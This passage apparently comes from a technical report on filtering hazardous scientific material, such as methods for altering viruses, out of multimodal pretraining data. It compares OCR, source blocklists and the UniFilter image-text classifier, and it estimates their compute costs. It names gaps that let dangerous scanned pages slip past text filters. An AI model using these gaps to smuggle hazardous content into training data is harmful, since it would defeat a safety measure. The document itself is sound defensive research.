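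Hugging Face could leave out the 13.7 per cent of files for which OCR produced no usable text. A developer training on images must decide whether to keep a page that has no transcript, and the cautious rule is to remove it. That rule doesn't help when the transcript looks complete but lacks a paragraph, or when the OCR program has filled a gap with invented text.

Some of the text that OCR misses may do little harm, because a page too faint for an OCR program may also be too faint for the model in training. But the model may still learn from a page that OCR cannot read, because it may train on many copies of that page or on other pages about the same subject, whereas an OCR program reads the page only once. OCR also returns very little text from a diagram with few words, such as a drawing of laboratory equipment.

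### Using information the developer already has

Developers can use less computation by running the text filter as usual and deleting the page images of every document it flags. They need only a record of which document each image came from. For a PDF exported from a word processor, this works about as well as the text filter does.

It fails on scans without a text layer and on web pictures whose captions do not reveal the subject. A scan of a paper from another site can also stay in the collection after a developer removes the paper's text version and page images, because a search for near-copies that compares text cannot match the scan to the text version.

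The developer could close most of this gap by dropping every image whose document has no usable text. That would also discard old books and reports that exist only as scans, which are one reason to train on page images.

The developer can also exclude whole sources without looking at any page. OpenAI already does something similar for copyright, using a US government list of notorious piracy markets as a signal when it decides which websites to leave out. A developer could make a similar list of journals and repositories that specialise in a dangerous subject. Catalogue data would do the same for books, as in Cargnelutti and colleagues' sorting of the Harvard collection into subject classes.

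This method does not depend on print quality or on how well a program reads. It works best when a few publishers produce most of the material, and badly for the storage services that rank high in FinePDFs. Excluding one of those services would discard a huge number of harmless documents, while keeping it would let in whatever people have uploaded. A general chemistry journal poses the same problem on a smaller scale. O'Brien and colleagues' results give some reason to accept the loss of harmless documents, since their models kept their general knowledge after the blocklist removed about 8 per cent of the documents.

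### UniFilter: a classifier that receives pictures and text

A classifier can also judge the image itself, without a transcript. *Train a Unified Multimodal Data Quality Classifier with Synthetic Data* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes one called UniFilter, which researchers from Amazon and two Californian universities built to choose good training data, not to remove dangerous data. Unlike CLIP, the usual tool, UniFilter can also score a web page or document that alternates several pictures with long passages of text.

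UniFilter has the same parts as a small vision-language model. Its vision encoder, SigLIP, receives each picture at 384 by 384 pixels. The next component averages neighbouring vectors from the encoder until 144 remain and converts them to the size the language model uses. The language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, has half a billion parameters and processes these visual tokens together with the text tokens, in their original order. The researchers replaced the part of this model that predicts the next token with a layer that outputs a single number, the quality score.

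To train it, they needed many examples with known scores. Human labelling is expensive, and different people apply a scale differently. Image generators tended to produce a narrow range of styles. The researchers therefore took real pictures from the web and had Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet write text of a requested quality for them. They call this "semi-synthetic" data.

| Score | Caption that Claude had to write | Document that Claude had to write |
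|---|---|---|
| 0 | Unrelated to the picture | Badly written, with unrelated pictures in arbitrary places |
| 1 | Marked errors in describing the picture | Readable, with pictures on the right topic but poorly matched to the text |
| 2 | One wrong detail | Factual errors, and pictures that add nothing to the text |
| 3 | Accurate and detailed | Well written, with pictures that add information |

The score of 2 forces the classifier to check details. If the only bad captions were unrelated ones, the classifier could do well by matching the general topic.

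To get varied pictures, the researchers sorted a large collection into 10,000 groups of similar images and took four from each. They did the same with illustrated documents. This gave 40,000 captions and 40,000 documents, to which they added 4,000 good captions from existing datasets. They trained UniFilter to predict the assigned scores as closely as possible.

On examples held back from training, UniFilter gave the right level 94.8 per cent of the time. A version with a language model three times as large reached 95.2 per cent but ran more slowly. UniFilter processes 130 samples per second, about the same as a CLIP filter on the same hardware. Claude also generated most of the held-back examples, so the accuracy figure measures how well UniFilter recognises the kinds of flaws Claude produces on request. Real web pages have other flaws, as Chen and colleagues found with their two-step filter.

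Wang and colleagues then tested UniFilter on real data by training models on the data it selected and comparing them with models trained on data chosen in other ways. The main comparison was with DFN, a version of CLIP that other researchers had trained further for filtering. The table gives the models' average accuracy on five sets of questions about pictures.

| Training data and test | No filter on documents | DFN | UniFilter |
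|---|---|---|---|
| Captions only | | 28.7% | 31.3% |
| Captions and documents, no worked examples in the prompt | 21.1% | 25.2% | 28.4% |
| Captions and documents, eight worked examples | 47.4% | 47.4% | 50.2% |
| Captions and documents, after further training on answering questions | | 35.0% | 38.1% |

UniFilter's gain of about three points is fairly steady across the rows. These models trained on 5 to 10 billion tokens, far fewer than a commercial model, so the gain might differ at full scale. In a separate test of CLIP models, UniFilter and DFN performed about equally.

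On TextVQA, a set of questions about writing in pictures, a model trained on captions chosen by UniFilter scored 32.5 per cent. A model trained on captions chosen by an older filter, which rates how well the caption is written, scored 35.2 per cent. Wang and colleagues suggest that the older filter might be the better choice for pretraining data meant to teach OCR.

A filter like UniFilter could even raise the share of hazardous documents in a training set, because it gives its highest score to detailed, comprehensive documents with pictures that add information. A well-illustrated laboratory manual fits that description even if its subject is hazardous.

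### Adapting the classifier to hazardous subjects

The biggest change would be in the training examples. Wang and colleagues kept each picture and varied the text around it, which works for quality because quality depends on how well the picture and text fit together. In a scanned page, the dangerous material is in the picture, so the picture has to vary. A program could create such examples from text that already has labels, such as the 198,184 documents that O'Brien and colleagues used for their classifier. It could render the text as page images in many typefaces and add stains, blur and crooked lines, and each image would keep the label of its text.

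Rendered pages would still be cleaner and more uniform than real scans, so the developer would need experts to label some real ones, at least for testing.

The idea behind UniFilter's score of 2 would also work well for page images. A useful set of examples would include harmless pages that closely resemble dangerous ones, such as a paper on vaccine storage next to a paper on altering a virus. It would be difficult to have a commercial model write the dangerous pages, since developers train such models to refuse. Wang and colleagues used a safety model to check that none of Claude's text was unsafe. Published papers are an easier source and don't require anyone to write new hazardous text.

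The images would also have to be larger. A page with 50 lines, shrunk to 384 pixels tall, has fewer than eight pixels per line, including the space between lines. In Shi's tests, letters 9 pixels tall were too small to read reliably. UniFilter also reduces the page to 144 vectors, so each vector would have to represent about four words of a 600-word page. At that size, a classifier might recognize a page from a biology journal by its layout and figures, but it could hardly tell a method for altering a virus from a review of hospital hygiene.

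UniFilter's users keep the best 15 to 30 per cent of a collection, and it matters little if a good document falls just below the cut. But a hazard filter has to find a few dangerous pages among very many. Suppose one page in a thousand is dangerous in a collection of 80 million. A classifier that catches 95 per cent of dangerous pages and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the others would miss 4,000 dangerous pages and flag about 4 million harmless ones. Fewer than 2 per cent of the flagged pages would be dangerous. A classifier about as accurate as UniFilter would therefore be reasonable for a first pass, but its results would need further checking before a final decision.

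A second step could run OCR on the 4 million flagged pages and apply a text classifier to the transcripts, as O'Brien and colleagues did after their blocklist. The 4,000 missed pages would never reach this step. The developer could miss fewer pages by making the image classifier flag more, but would then have to run OCR on more pages.

### What OCR would cost

The PDFs that Zhang and colleagues used for visual pretraining yielded about 80 billion tokens of extracted text, or 80 million pages if a page holds 1,000 tokens. Hugging Face reached 5.17 pages per second with RolmOCR on one H100 chip. At that speed, reading every page would take 80,000,000 ÷ 5.17 ≈ 15.5 million seconds, or about 4,300 chip-hours. The training run took roughly 36 hours on 128 accelerators, or about 4,600 chip-hours. If the two kinds of chip are comparable, reading every page would have taken nearly as much computing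 as the training run.

OCR seems to take even more computation when compared with training on the page images alone. Only a sixth of the tokens in the visual arm came from page images. If every token took the same amount of computation, training on the page images used about 770 of the 4,600 chip-hours, and OCR would take more than five times as many chip-hours as that training.

Reading a page with RolmOCR takes more compute than training Qwen3.5-35B-A3B on it. RolmOCR has 7 billion parameters and writes out the page one token at a time. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B uses about 3 billion parameters per token and, on the same assumption about page length, receives each page as only 250 visual tokens.

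The answer also depends heavily on the page length, which is a guess, and on how many pages need OCR.

| Pages sent to OCR | Speed, pages per second | Number of pages | Chip-hours | Compared with the training run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All, at 500 text tokens a page | 5.17 | 160 million | 8,600 | 187% |
| All, at 1,000 | 5.17 | 80 million | 4,300 | 93% |
| All, at 2,000 | 5.17 | 40 million | 2,150 | 47% |
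| All, at 1,000 | 10.34 | 80 million | 2,150 | 47% |
| All, at 1,000 | 51.7 | 80 million | 430 | 9% |
| 13% without usable text, at 1,000 | 5.17 | 10.4 million | 560 | 12% |
| 5% flagged by an image classifier, at 1,000 | 5.17 | 4 million | 215 | 5% |

Scientific pages with many formulas and tables produce more text tokens than pages of ordinary prose, which would lower the number of pages. RolmOCR dates from 2025, and the rows with higher speeds give the cost if a newer OCR model read two or ten times as many pages per second. Those two speeds are hypothetical and were not measured.

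The 13 per cent in the sixth row is Hugging Face's figure for the share of web PDFs that need OCR. It may be too high for scientific papers, because most now begin as word-processor or typesetting files. For papers that don't need OCR, the developer could filter the text layer, which takes very little compute to extract. The filter would miss the words in pasted screenshots and photographs, which the model would still receive as pixels.

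The last row leaves out the time needed to run the image classifier. At UniFilter's speed of 130 samples per second, 80 million pages would take about 170 hours, assuming that figure is for one chip and that a page counts as one sample. A page image at the limit Hugging Face set for RolmOCR, 2,048 visual tokens, has about 14 times as many tokens as a UniFilter picture. If the time grows in proportion, the classifier would need about 2,400 hours. That is still less than OCR would take, since a classifier outputs one number instead of a transcript, but it removes most of the advantage of a fast first step. A developer would probably look for the smallest image size at which the classifier can still separate dangerous pages from harmless ones.

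These comparisons all use a small training run. The computation needed for OCR depends on the number of pages, while the computation needed for training also grows with the size of the model. Training a model that used 100 billion parameters per token, about 33 times as many as Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, would take about 33 times the computation on the same data. Running OCR on every page would then add about 3 per cent, compared with the 0.83 per cent that O'Brien and colleagues' text filter added to the computation for their training run.

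The costs are modest even for the small run. Poznanski and colleagues put the cost of olmOCR at $190 per million pages, or about $15,000 for 80 million. The WMDP datasets and tests cost more than ten times that to make, so the expert labels could easily cost more than the OCR.

RolmOCR would need about 54,000 chip-hours to read a billion images, the smallest collection consistent with OpenAI's summary, if each image took as long as a full page. Most web pictures have far fewer words than a full page. A developer with 10,000 of these chips could finish in under six hours.
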